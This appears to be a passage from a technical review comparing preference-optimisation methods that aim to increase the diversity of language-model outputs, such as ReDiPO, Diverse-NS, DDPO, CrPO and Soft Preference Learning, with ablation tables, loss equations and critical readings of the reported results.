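To find out which steps matter, Samuel and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B with one part of the pipeline removed or replaced. In MTBench, a language model scores answers to 80 multi-turn questions on a scale of 1 to 10. HarmBench measures how often a model fulfils harmful requests.

| Version | distinct_k | MTBench | IFEval (%) | HarmBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
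| Instruct model | 5.57 | 6.919 | 82.3 | 10.4 |
| Full ReDiPO | 7.43 | 7.050 | 84.3 | 8.3 |
| Random pairs | 5.76 | 6.956 | 83.2 | 10.4 |
| No rewriting | 6.64 | 6.812 | 82.6 | 10.0 |
| No quality filter | 7.21 | 6.706 | 83.2 | 9.2 |
| No reward band | 7.18 | 6.890 | 82.3 | 9.6 |

Random pairing eliminated 90 per cent of the gain in distinct_k, so training on a pool that contains base-model ideas is not enough; the label must also favour the less typical response. This is the strongest result in the table because the difference of 1.67 is much larger than the uncertainty of about 0.5 on each score.

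Leaving out the rewriting step reduced the gain by 42 per cent. Samuel and colleagues infer that rewriting makes base responses more usable as candidates. Without it, fewer drafts may pass the quality filter, or raw drafts may win pairs through their style. The final scores do not distinguish between these explanations.

The evidence that the filter and the band protect quality is much weaker. Removing either one changed the MTBench score by no more than its uncertainty of about 0.35. Both ablated versions also did slightly worse on IFEval and HarmBench, but every comparison uses the same single run of full ReDiPO, with the settings that gave the highest distinct_k of nine combinations in a sweep. If that run was somewhat lucky, every ablation would look harmful.

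The MTBench score of full ReDiPO also varies, from 7.050 in the ablation results to 6.956 in the main results and the sweep. The lower figure matches the score for random pairs, so a copying error is possible. If 6.956 is correct, full ReDiPO did no better than random pairs on MTBench, and removing the band lowered the score by only 0.07.

No ablation applies the same pairing rule to instruct responses alone. That test would measure the base model's contribution, which is the most distinctive claim about the pipeline. The loss from skipping the rewriting step is only indirect evidence of this contribution, because the version without rewriting still trained on base responses.

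### Matching length

Responses with equal rewards can differ in length. If unusual responses tend to be shorter, training on them also teaches the model to write less. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) applied DivPO's rule to very short stories and found that the chosen responses were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. This is a large difference, since the starting models' test stories averaged 123 words for Llama-3.1-8B and 74 for OLMo-2-7B. Shorter texts tended to score higher on both the ArmoRM reward and the paper's diversity measure, which was based on how unpredictable a response's tokens were.

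Diverse-NS gets its varied answers by having the model write a second story. The model first writes a story of about five sentences that includes three given words. It then receives a follow-up message rejecting that story and requesting another with a completely different plot, different characters and exactly the same number of words, without a stock opening such as "Once upon". The first story becomes a candidate for the rejected response, and the second a candidate for the chosen response. The training prompt contains only the original request, so DPO teaches the model to write stories like the second one without the follow-up message.

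A pair enters the dataset only if it meets all four conditions:

- the second story's reward is at least the median for first stories;
- its reward is higher than that of the first story;
- its diversity score is also higher;
- the two stories differ in length by at most five words.

This rule keeps the two stories nearly equal in length. Unlike ReDiPO, it does not match quality, since the chosen story must score higher on both reward and diversity. Of 200,000 pairs per model, little more than 3,000 met the conditions. Deshpande and colleagues trained on the 3,000 with the largest diversity gains and used the same number for DivPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B on their own stories, and OLMo-2-13B on OLMo-2-7B's stories.

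The tests included 100 personas, 100 lists of ten unrelated words, and 70 new stories. The persona columns give the number of different values among 100 outputs, and the word column gives the share of different words across all lists.

| Model | Training | First names | Cities | Occupations | Different words (%) | Story reward | Story length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 65 | 33 | 41 | 45.8 | 0.1451 | 123 |
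| | DivPO | 61 | 31 | 39 | 45.9 | 0.1495 | 111 |
| | Diverse-NS | 69 | 42 | 49 | 49.1 | 0.1405 | 139 |
| OLMo-2-7B | None | 33 | 31 | 52 | 61.4 | 0.1435 | 74 |
| | DivPO | 33 | 30 | 55 | 60.8 | 0.1441 | 62 |
| | Diverse-NS | 34 | 27 | 61 | 63.3 | 0.1464 | 84 |
| OLMo-2-13B | None | 41 | 35 | 19 | 34.2 | 0.1571 | 86 |
| | DivPO | 41 | 35 | 19 | 33.4 | 0.1589 | 72 |
| | Diverse-NS | 45 | 39 | 20 | 32.6 | 0.1590 | 101 |

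Diverse-NS raised eight of the nine persona counts, by an average of four values across all nine, while DivPO left them roughly unchanged. The models had trained only on stories, so this is some evidence that the added variety carries over to other tasks. This test is much harder than Lanchantin and colleagues' persona experiment, where DivPO trained on personas directly. But the individual differences are small. One more first name in 100 outputs is negligible, and OLMo-2-7B named fewer cities than before.

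Deshpande and colleagues describe the effect on quality as "minor reduction or gains" in their abstract. Story rewards fell slightly for Llama and rose slightly for both OLMo models, always by much less than the variation between stories. They write that Diverse-NS raised Llama's reward and the other methods lowered it, but in their figures it fell from 0.1451 to 0.1405 with Diverse-NS and rose with DivPO.

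Although the paired stories were nearly equal in length, the trained models' stories were 13 to 17 per cent longer. The researchers suspect that the dataset contained too many pairs of long stories. The extra length may have raised scores on their main measure of story diversity, the average distance in meaning between words in a text, because longer texts tend to score higher. They therefore also ranked each story against others of the same length. For OLMo-2-7B, Diverse-NS still ranked above DivPO on most measures of vocabulary. But a model can use a rich vocabulary and still write similar stories each time, so the persona counts and word lists are better evidence of variety between answers.

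A version that needs less compute replaced the reward and the diversity score with two vocabulary statistics. The statistics correlated only weakly with the scores they replaced (0.24 and 0.20), but the persona counts rose by about as much. So the second-draft prompt and the length rule may matter more than the exact scores used for filtering.

DivPO can lengthen answers as well as shorten them. In Samuel and colleagues' re-implementation, LLaMA's NoveltyBench answers grew from 131 words to 182. ReDiPO, which has no length rule, made Qwen's and OLMo's answers about a quarter longer but left LLaMA's at about the same length. LLaMA's distinct_k still rose by 44 per cent, so longer answers cannot explain ReDiPO's gains on every model.

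### Comparing sets of answers

A pair of single responses can express variety only indirectly. Take a request to describe a software engineer. Neither a man nor a woman is the better answer, but ten answers that include both may be better than ten that describe only men. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) uses this example to argue for preferences between groups of responses. Its version of DPO replaces each response's log ratio $h(y)$ with the average over a group:

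$$m = \beta\left(\frac{1}{|G_w|}\sum_{y \in G_w} h(y) \;-\; \frac{1}{|G_l|}\sum_{y \in G_l} h(y)\right),$$

where $G_w$ is the preferred group and $G_l$ the rejected one.

A loss that averages over each group rewards variety only through the choice of groups, as in ReDiPO. If the preferred group contains one description of a woman and one of a man, and the rejected group contains the same description of the man twice, the margin reduces to $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,(h(\text{woman}) - h(\text{man}))$. This is the margin of an ordinary pair with $\beta$ halved, so the loss keeps favouring the woman even after the model produces both descriptions equally often.

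A later variant joins several answers into one long response. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, pair a list of varied answers with a list of near-copies. For the preferred list, a model repeatedly paraphrases the correct answer, with all its previous versions as input each time. For the rejected list, its input is only the original answer, and it must produce a near-copy. The process makes nine variants per question, and DPO training uses at most 1,000 pairs. The two lists in each pair should contain the same facts but differ in wording.

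Someone who wants ideas for monsters needs answers that differ in more than wording. Variation in meaning can also help detect false answers. *Semantic entropy* measures this variation by sampling several answers to a question, grouping those that mean the same, and calculating the entropy over the groups. High entropy indicates uncertainty, but the method misses errors that the model repeats in every sample. When Llama 3 8B Instruct answered questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, about 12 per cent of its false answers were identical in all ten samples.

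When asked what colour the Denver Broncos wore in Super Bowl 50, a model answered "Orange" nine times before diversity training. The correct answer is white. After training, its nine answers included deep blue, black and gold, and silver and white. All were still wrong, but the differences between them now made the error detectable. When asked which substance yields oxygen and hydrogen through electrolysis, the model went from repeating "Water" nine times to giving nine phrases that all still referred to water. According to the researchers, training varies the wording everywhere but changes the meaning mainly where the model does not know the answer.

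The study tested three models on three question sets and measured AUROC, the probability that a false answer has higher semantic entropy than a correct one. Using DPO to prefer varied lists raised AUROC in eight of nine cases, from an average of 0.712 to 0.746. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which did not aim for diversity, reached 0.736, so much of the improvement may come from fine-tuning itself. But supervised fine-tuning cut accuracy on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge set, by 4 to 14 points, while accuracy after DPO stayed within 3 points of the starting model on all three sets.

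It is less clear why training on lists should affect separate samples. The probability of a list is a product of terms, and every term after the first depends on the answers already written. Most of the training signal therefore concerns how to continue a list, but the tests sample each answer independently. The results suggest that some of the variety learned from lists carries over to independent samples, at least for short factual answers.

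Earlier work suggests that DPO helps more when the model is used the way it was trained. Li, Dai and Li (2025), in *Generating Diverse Training Samples for Relation Extraction with Large Language Models*, trained a model to write example sentences for a classifier. The prompt contained earlier examples, and the rejected responses included copies and near-copies of them, along with wrongly labelled sentences. DPO improved the resulting classifier in 11 of 12 settings when the model wrote examples one at a time, as it had in training, but in only 7 of 11 when it wrote them all at once.

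## Weighting pairs instead of selecting them

Selecting pairs amounts to giving every possible pair a weight of zero or one. In the earlier example, six responses form 15 possible pairs, and DivPO with ρ = 0.25 gives C over D a weight of 1 and the other 14 a weight of 0. Graded weights let training use more pairs, with some counting more than others. This suits collections of human writing, where new answers are expensive and a strict selection rule would leave many of the existing ones unused.

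Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, used graded weights to train models on stories. Their method, diversified DPO (DDPO), multiplies the loss on each pair by a number $\delta$ that reflects how much the chosen response differs from the other responses to the same prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\delta(y_w)\,\log \sigma(m)\big],$$

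where $m$ is the margin of ordinary DPO. Unusual winners count for more and typical winners for less, but quality alone (here, readers' votes) decides which response wins.

### From distance to weight

The weight starts from a response's *deviation*, its average distance from the other $N-1$ responses to the prompt:

$$d(y_i) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\Big(1 - \cos\big(E(y_i), E(y_j)\big)\Big).$$

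Chung and colleagues use two embedding models for $E$. One places texts close together if they have similar meanings, and the other if their style suggests the same person might have written them. Deviation averages over all the other responses, so in a large pool, a near-copy of a response lowers its deviation far less than it lowers ReDiPO's marginal diversity.

Three steps turn deviations into weights:

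1. For each prompt, the lowest deviation becomes 0, the highest becomes 1, and the others fall in between. If all are equal, each becomes 0.5.
2. The version that combines meaning and style multiplies the two values and takes the square root.
3. A common factor scales the values so that they add up to the number of responses to the prompt.

Suppose four people have written monster stories for the same prompt, and only meaning counts:

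| Story | Average distance | After step 1 | Weight if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ghost | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Second ghost | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Golem | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Mole | 0.60 | 1 | 2 |

A pair in which the mole story is the preferred response counts three times as much as one in which the second ghost story is, and a pair in which the first ghost story is preferred doesn't count at all. The scaling doesn't depend on how varied the pool is. Average distances of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 would produce the same four weights, even though the stories would be about equally unusual.

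When a prompt has only two responses, the distance between them is the same for both, so both get a weight of 1 and DDPO becomes ordinary DPO. At least half of the training prompts in Chung and colleagues' experiments had exactly two responses, but these supplied only about a quarter to a third of all pairs, because prompts with more responses supply more pairs.

### How weights change what the model learns

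A weight multiplies the whole gradient of its pair:

$$\nabla_\theta\big[-\delta \log \sigma(m)\big] = -\,\delta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The square brackets contain the direction of the step, and $\delta$ affects only its size. At equal margins, a pair with a weight of 0.8 produces a step four times as large as one with a weight of 0.2. The difference shrinks during training because the heavier pair's margin tends to grow faster. When that margin reaches 1.95, the two steps are the same size if the lighter pair's margin is still 0.

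Weights matter more when pairs conflict. Without conflict, they mainly affect how quickly the model learns each pair, since the loss on every pair keeps falling as its margin grows. Suppose 100 pairs compare a ghost story with a mole story, readers prefer the ghost story in 60 of them, and the model learns a single margin between the two ideas. The unweighted loss is lowest at a margin of $\log(60/40) \approx 0.41$ in favour of ghost stories. If the pairs won by ghost stories have a weight of 0.5 and those won by mole stories have a weight of 1.5, the totals become 30 and 60, and the best margin becomes $\log(60/30) \approx 0.69$ in favour of mole stories. The weights have reversed the overall preference without changing the preferred story in any pair. At β = 0.1, the weighted optimum multiplies the odds of a mole story by 1,024 relative to the reference model, while the unweighted optimum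 divides them by 58. Training would normally stop well before reaching either optimum.

Chung and colleagues apply the same weights to odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which combines fine-tuning and preference training in one stage and needs no reference model. Their diversified version, DORPO, minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\delta(y_w)\left(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right)\right)\right], \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

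The first term trains the model to imitate the chosen response, the second trains it to favour that response over the rejected one, and λ balances the two. Because the weight multiplies both terms, an unusual story also counts for more as an example to imitate. This gives DORPO a direct way to make rare answers more likely, whereas the DDPO loss can fall just because the rejected response becomes less likely.

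### Results on human stories

The training data came from a Reddit forum where users post writing prompts and others reply with stories. The dataset contained 421,330 stories for 95,805 prompts, with an average length of about 500 words. Chung and colleagues first paired stories that were at least five votes apart, then paired the remaining stories, leaving out ties. They fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on the stories before training them with DPO or DDPO at β = 0.1. They applied ORPO and DORPO directly to the pretrained models.

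Each trained model wrote four stories for each of 1,000 new prompts. The researchers measured semantic and stylistic diversity as the average distance between the four stories, using the same embedding models that had produced the weights. To measure quality, they trained a reward model to predict Reddit votes. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the real votes, so it is only a rough guide.

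Compared with ordinary DPO, weighting by meaning raised semantic diversity, weighting by style raised stylistic diversity, and the combined weight raised both. The reward fell for Llama weighted by meaning and Mistral weighted by style, but not for the other four DDPO models. DORPO showed a similar pattern relative to ORPO. Llama with the combined weight was the best model overall. Its stories were nearly as varied in meaning as the human ones and slightly less varied in style. Its reward was slightly below GPT-4o's when GPT-4o was told to write something very different from its previous stories.

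Much of the lead in variety over GPT-4o probably comes from the data, because the models trained with ordinary DPO on the same human stories also varied more than GPT-4o did, even with those instructions. Only the comparison with DPO isolates the effect of the weights.

As a human check, five of the researchers compared sets of four stories for 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They read summaries of about 100 words, and three researchers judged each comparison.

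| Question | Opponent | DDPO (%) | Opponent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which set has the best story? | GPT-4o | 68 | 24 |
| Which set has the best story? | DPO | 50 | 34 |
| Which set is more diverse? | GPT-4o | 100 | 0 |
| Which set is more diverse? | DPO | 62 | 26 |

The diversity advantage over DPO is less certain than the reported significance level of 0.001 suggests. The test treats the 62 per cent win rate and the 26 per cent loss rate as independent samples, but both come from the same 50 comparisons. A sign test on the 31 wins and 13 losses gives a p-value of about 0.01. In the comparison with DPO, the judges also agreed little better than chance on which set was more diverse, with an agreement score of 0.12, compared with 0.95 in the comparison with GPT-4o. Quality is hard to judge from summaries, which hide clumsy sentences, and the quality question also favours varied sets, since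 a set with more spread may contain a better best story even if its average is no higher.

One published example suggests that DDPO may make a model follow the prompt less closely. The prompt was a line of dialogue in which someone tells a trembling lover, "You are king now", and asks why he is shaking. GPT-4o wrote three stories about a nervous new ruler and one about a nervous new manager. The DDPO model wrote about a president, a couple sheltering from a storm, a child who meets sea spirits while diving, and a young bear prince. Its stories are much more varied, but going by their one-line summaries, two of the four have no king, even a metaphorical one. This is only one example, but Samuel and colleagues also found that DDPO weakened instruction-following in Qwen3-4B.

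### Too few responses per prompt

Chung and colleagues repeated the training with different limits on the number of responses per prompt. With a limit above four, the combined weight gave more diversity than DPO at a similar or slightly lower reward, but with a limit of four, the reward fell. They suspected that the drop came from pairs with a weight of zero, which make up a larger share of the data when each prompt has few responses.

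Multiplying the two parts of the combined weight makes this worse. A story gets zero weight if it has the lowest deviation in *either* meaning or style, so a prompt can lose two winners instead of one. If the two rankings are unrelated to each other and to quality, a prompt with four responses loses about 44 per cent of its pairs, compared with about 16 per cent for a prompt with twelve.

Raising every weight below 0.1 to 0.1 brought the reward back to DPO's level, which supports this explanation. It also removed some of the added diversity, especially in meaning. Using the highest-quality stories as winners raised the reward above DPO's but also reduced diversity somewhat. With either change, DDPO still produced more varied stories than DPO.

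DDPO also produced more varied stories than DivPO, but the comparison put DivPO at a disadvantage. Chung and colleagues took the top and bottom quarters of each pool by rank, instead of using a share of the reward range. To keep the datasets similar in size, they loosened this filter for prompts with few responses, and they kept every response when a prompt had no more than the limit. At least three-quarters of the prompts had four responses or fewer, so DivPO had no selection to make for those prompts. The result shows that weighting makes better use of small pools, but not how the methods compare when a model can sample 32 responses to every prompt.

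### Several creativity scores in one weight

*Creative Preference Optimization* replaces the single diversity score in DDPO with a weighted sum of four scores for the chosen response:

$$w(y_w) = \lambda_d\,\delta + \lambda_n\,\nu + \lambda_s\,\xi + \lambda_q\,\gamma.$$

The λ values control how much each score counts. The method, CrPO, scales all four scores to lie between 0 and 1:

- *Diversity* (δ) is the average distance in meaning from the other chosen responses to the prompt.
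- *Novelty* (ν) starts from the average distance in meaning between the words of a response, and measures how far this departs from the level typical of the prompt's chosen responses. A response can therefore count as novel because its words are unusually closely related.
- *Surprise* (ξ) measures how improbable the text is under another language model, Gemma-2-27B.
- *Quality* (γ) is a reward model's score.

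With $\lambda_d = 1$ and the others at 0, the loss has the same form as DDPO's.

The training data, MuCE, came from psychological tests of creativity, with tasks such as inventing new uses for a rope or proposing a scientific hypothesis. Raters scored each answer for creativity, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair became the chosen response. The English preference set contains 42,058 pairs but only 142 prompts. These labels already favour original answers, so even ordinary DPO on this dataset outperformed GPT-4o and other existing models in the paper's overall results. Most CrPO models did better than DPO.

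The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. For each dimension, the model whose weight included that score did best on it in testing, without losing much quality. This confirms that the weights have an effect, but training and testing used the same formulas. Adding the quality score to the weight raised quality but lowered the targeted score. On NoveltyBench, a more independent test, the CrPO models produced a greater number of different answers than any model on the leaderboard at the time, although a model trained only by supervised fine-tuning scored higher on quality.

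Human judges also preferred CrPO. In 320 comparisons of sentence completions, they found the version with diversity, novelty and surprise more creative than GPT-4o, the original Llama model and the DPO and SFT versions. The version that added quality did slightly worse. The test used only four prompts, and judges saw only each model's best four outputs by the researchers' own automatic score, so it is weak evidence about typical outputs.

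Raising the λ values above 0.5 brought little further gain on most dimensions. This is expected if only one score was active at a time, because λ then multiplies every pair's weight by the same factor and leaves their relative weights unchanged.

When the scores are added, a high score on one dimension can also make up for a low score on another. With all λ values at 1, a nonsensical response with a surprise score of 1 and zeros elsewhere gets the same weight as a response with 0.25 on every score. Multiplying the scores would prevent this. Darling, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier, multiplies quality by diversity, but that doesn't guarantee a gain in both. *Creative Priming* (2026) reports a comparison in which Darling raised quality from 90.5 to 93.6 while diversity fell from 12.3 to 11.7.

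### What a weight cannot change

If readers prefer a typical ghost story to an original mole story, DDPO trains the model to make the mole story less likely. A low weight reduces this effect but cannot reverse it. ReDiPO would label the mole story as the winner if the two rewards were close enough. A weight also cannot help an idea that never wins a pair, because only winners receive weights.

The weight also doesn't depend on how unusual the rejected response is. In the pool of four stories, choosing the mole story over another has a weight of 2 whether the rejected story is about a ghost or the golem. Rejecting a ghost story moves probability from a common idea to a rare one, but rejecting the golem story suppresses one rare idea in favour of another, with the highest weight in the pool. DivPO avoids many pairs of this second kind by rejecting typical responses.

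A rare winner gains weight even if it is poor. A chosen response only has to beat its partner, and the median story in the Reddit data had just two votes. A rambling story that ignores the prompt might beat a worse one by a single vote, and could then get the highest weight because it differs so much from every other story. DivPO's reward threshold and ReDiPO's quality floor are meant to exclude such responses, whereas DDPO relies on the preference data being good. Harmful winners can gain weight in the same way, since the MuCE data includes tests of malevolent creativity, in which a harmful answer can win for its originality. The CrPO researchers noticed that their models gave more unsafe or toxic responses, even when not prompted for them, but they report no measurements of this.

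Embedding distance may also miss the kinds of variety that readers notice. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* finds that stories still converge on similar emotional arcs and types of opening after training with methods meant to preserve diversity. If an embedding model places two tragedies far apart because one is set in space, a weight based on that distance would count them as different even if they follow the same emotional arc.

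### Changing the KL term instead

Soft Preference Learning (SPL) leaves the pairs alone and changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, start from the fact that the KL divergence has two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - H(\pi).$$

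The cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is high when the policy gives responses that the reference model finds unlikely, and $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy. In DPO, β controls both, so the only way to reward variety more is to hold the policy closer to the reference model. SPL gives entropy its own coefficient, α:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha\, H(\pi) - \beta\, H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

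The optimum is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\alpha\big) \;\propto\; \pi^*_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}.$$

When α = β, this is ordinary DPO. Raising α above β flattens the DPO optimum as a temperature of α/β would, but applied to complete responses rather than individual tokens. In the earlier example with two answers, DPO at β = 0.1 turned reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.92 and 0.08. With α = 0.2, SPL gives 0.77 and 0.23. SPL also reduces imbalances that come from the reference model. If the rewards are equal and the reference probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, DPO leaves the probabilities unchanged, while SPL with the same settings gives 0.81 and 0.19.

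Slocum and colleagues present this partly as a question of fair representation. If 80 per cent of people prefer one answer and 20 per cent another, DPO at β = 0.1 gives the majority's answer about 99.9999 per cent of the time, assuming the reference model favours neither. At α = 1, SPL would give the two answers 80 and 20 per cent of the time. In practice, values of α between β and 1 worked best, perhaps because much of the disagreement in preference data is error, and exaggerating the majority's choice filters out some of it.

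Like DPO, SPL can train directly on pairs, with the loss

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\alpha \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This loss also weights pairs, though less visibly than DDPO does. When training starts, the policy equals the reference model, and the expression inside σ is $(\alpha - \beta)$ times the log-probability difference between the two responses. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, this expression starts at −1 for a pair whose chosen response is $e^{10}$ times less likely than the rejected one, and at +1 for a pair whose chosen response is $e^{10}$ times more likely. The first pair gets 2.7 times the weight of the second. This extra weight shrinks as the rare response becomes more likely, whereas DDPO's weights are fixed. The weighting also favours long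 responses, as the whole-response probability score does.

Raising the ordinary sampling temperature damages long answers because it flattens the probability distribution for every token. Suppose a higher temperature raises the chance of a nonsensical token from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The chance of generating 200 tokens without one then falls from 82 to 13 per cent. At the SPL optimum, a response that was more likely than another stays more likely. This only partly protects good answers, because there are far more nonsensical texts than sensible ones, and their small probabilities add up.

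To compare the two approaches, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on a public dataset of human preferences. They plotted each of three quality measures against each of three diversity measures, and SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine combinations. In six of them, SPL beat every sampling method they tried, including methods that cut off the least likely tokens. Quality still fell at high values of α, but the answers did not become mostly nonsense.

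The extra variety also helped on hard mathematics problems when the model could try many times. Slocum and colleagues estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of DPO's attempts were duplicates. On the hardest GSM8K problems, SPL solved as many in 84 attempts as DPO did in 128. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, since concentrating on the most likely solution helps when that solution is usually right.

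SPL doesn't use an embedding model, so it avoids the errors such a model would introduce, but it also cannot favour new ideas over new wording. Slocum and colleagues suggest that future work build diversity measures based on meaning into preference learning, which is close to what DDPO does with its weights.

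## How many pairs to keep and how to share them out

A pool of 32 responses contains 496 possible pairs. DivPO trains on one pair from each pool, and ReDiPO trains on several. A method's *pair budget* limits how many pairs it trains on and sets how those pairs are divided among prompts and responses. The budget affects variety because a prompt that supplies no pairs has no direct influence on training. If the model passes through the data only once, the budget also determines how long it trains.

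### Four kinds of limit

The methods described so far, and the experiments that compare them, use four rules:

- *One pair per prompt.* This is DivPO's rule.
- *A share of each prompt's pairs.* ReDiPO ranks a prompt's eligible pairs by *diversity gap*, the difference in marginal diversity between the two responses, and keeps the top share α. Samuel and colleagues set α at 25 per cent.
- *A cap on each response.* ReDiPO also limits how many pairs may contain the same response. Once a response reaches the cap, the pipeline discards its lower-ranked pairs.
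- *A global limit.* The pairs from all prompts compete in one ranking, and only the top N enter training.

Suppose two prompts have 20 eligible pairs each. Every pair from the first prompt has a diversity gap of 0.5, and every pair from the second has a gap of 0.1.

| Rule | Pairs from the first prompt | Pairs from the second prompt | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair per prompt | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
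| Top half of each prompt's pairs | 10 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Global top 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.5 |

The global limit gives the widest average gap but drops the second prompt. That prompt may need the most attention, because gaps are small when all the responses in a pool are similar. But a gap of 0.1 may reflect a quirk of the embedding model more than a real difference between two ideas. The DPO loss gives pairs with large and small gaps the same initial weight, so keeping the second prompt also means training on less reliable labels.

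Keeping the same percentage of pairs from every prompt also gives prompts unequal influence, because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of responses. A prompt with ten responses has 45 possible pairs, and one with thirty has 435. If all the pairs were eligible, keeping a quarter would leave about 11 from the first prompt and 109 from the second, so the second would have about ten times the influence.

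The cap deals with a different imbalance, in which one response appears in too many of the selected pairs. Suppose a pool contains one golem response with a marginal diversity of 0.6 and 19 ghost responses with 0.1 each. Of the 190 possible pairs, only the 19 that contain the golem have any diversity gap, so the top 10 per cent would all be golem-over-ghost pairs. If the golem response contained a factual error or an odd turn of phrase, all 19 pairs would reinforce it. A cap of three would keep only three of them. Samuel and colleagues write the cap as $k$, which is also their symbol for the 16 responses sampled from each model, so the cap was presumably 16. That is a loose limit, since no response in a pool of 17 or fewer can appear in more than 16 pairs.

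### From 176,000 responses to 31,000 pairs or fewer

ReDiPO's filters reduce the data far more than the limits on pairs might suggest. Samuel and colleagues give these counts for the three models:

| | LLaMA-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses sampled | 175,648 | 176,352 | 176,376 |
| Responses left after the safety and quality filters | 71,203 | 77,017 | 90,431 |
| Prompts dropped | 3,560 | 2,392 | 2,035 |
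| Prompts kept | 1,925 | 3,095 | 3,452 |
| Preference pairs | 15,957 | 25,577 | 31,185 |
| Pairs per kept prompt | 8.3 | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| Training steps | 998 | 1,599 | 1,949 |

Nearly two-thirds of LLaMA's prompts and 44 per cent of OLMo's were dropped, so their budget is zero whatever the value of α. These are probably the prompts on which the base model did worst compared with the instruct model, so the final dataset leans towards requests the base model could already handle. The counts don't show whether factual questions, brainstorming or creative writing lost the most prompts.

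The dataset has fewer pairs per prompt than the stated rules suggest. A prompt that the pipeline dropped can have had at most 17 responses left, 16 from the instruct model and one from the base model. Qwen's remaining prompts must therefore have averaged at least 16 responses, which gives about 120 possible pairs per prompt. Keeping a quarter of these would leave about 30, but the dataset contains nine per prompt. A cap of 16 would remove too few pairs to explain the difference. Either the reward band excluded most pairs, which would make ε = 6 stricter than it sounds, or the code applied a tighter cap.

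Each model made one pass through its pairs in batches of 16, so LLaMA trained for about half as many steps as Qwen. LLaMA had 38 per cent fewer pairs than OLMo but gained more variety, with distinct_k rising by 2.26 compared with 1.86 for OLMo. The two models trained with different learning rates and values of β, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the number of pairs.

### The sweep over ε and α

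A better test is to vary the budget on one model, as Samuel and colleagues did when they trained OLMo-3-7B with three reward-band widths and three shares of each prompt's pairs. For comparison, the original instruct model scored 5.57 on distinct_k and 6.919 on MTBench.

| ε | α | distinct_k | MTBench | IFEval (%) | HarmBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 6.30 | 7.138 | 83.6 | 11.3 |
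| 1 | 0.25 | 6.93 | 7.125 | 83.7 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 7.17 | 7.081 | 82.4 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 7.00 | 7.069 | 83.2 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 7.09 | 6.975 | 83.2 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 7.18 | 7.044 | 82.6 | 10.8 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 7.35 | 6.994 | 84.3 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 7.43 | 6.956 | 84.3 | 8.3 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 7.23 | 6.888 | 83.7 | 9.6 |

The paper's account of α does not match these figures. According to its appendix, changing α at a fixed ε shifts distinct_k by no more than 0.08, and α = 0.25 gives or ties for the best score each time. The scores actually vary by 0.87 at ε = 1, 0.18 at ε = 3 and 0.20 at ε = 6. The best score comes from α = 0.50 at ε = 1 and ε = 3, and from α = 0.25 only at ε = 6. The difference between α = 0.10 and α = 0.25 at ε = 6 is 0.08, so the appendix's claim may be a generalisation from that one comparison.

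The evidence for the account of ε is stronger. At every α, a wider band gave a higher distinct_k and a lower MTBench score. If the nine runs were independent and ε had no effect, the chance of MTBench falling with each increase in ε at all three values of α would be about 1 in 216. But the average MTBench score fell by only 0.17 from ε = 1 to ε = 6, about half the uncertainty of a single score. Eight of the nine models still scored above the instruct model on MTBench, and IFEval scores did not fall.

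Much of the apparent benefit of a wide band may come from having more pairs. A narrow band leaves fewer eligible pairs, and α = 0.10 keeps only a tenth of those, so the combination with the lowest distinct_k also had the smallest dataset. At α = 0.50, widening the band from 1 to 6 raised distinct_k by only 0.06. If larger reward differences themselves increased variety, the gain should have persisted at this α. Having more pairs would also explain why distinct_k rose from 6.30 to 7.17 at ε = 1 when α increased from 0.10 to 0.50, since the model trained on about five times as many pairs.

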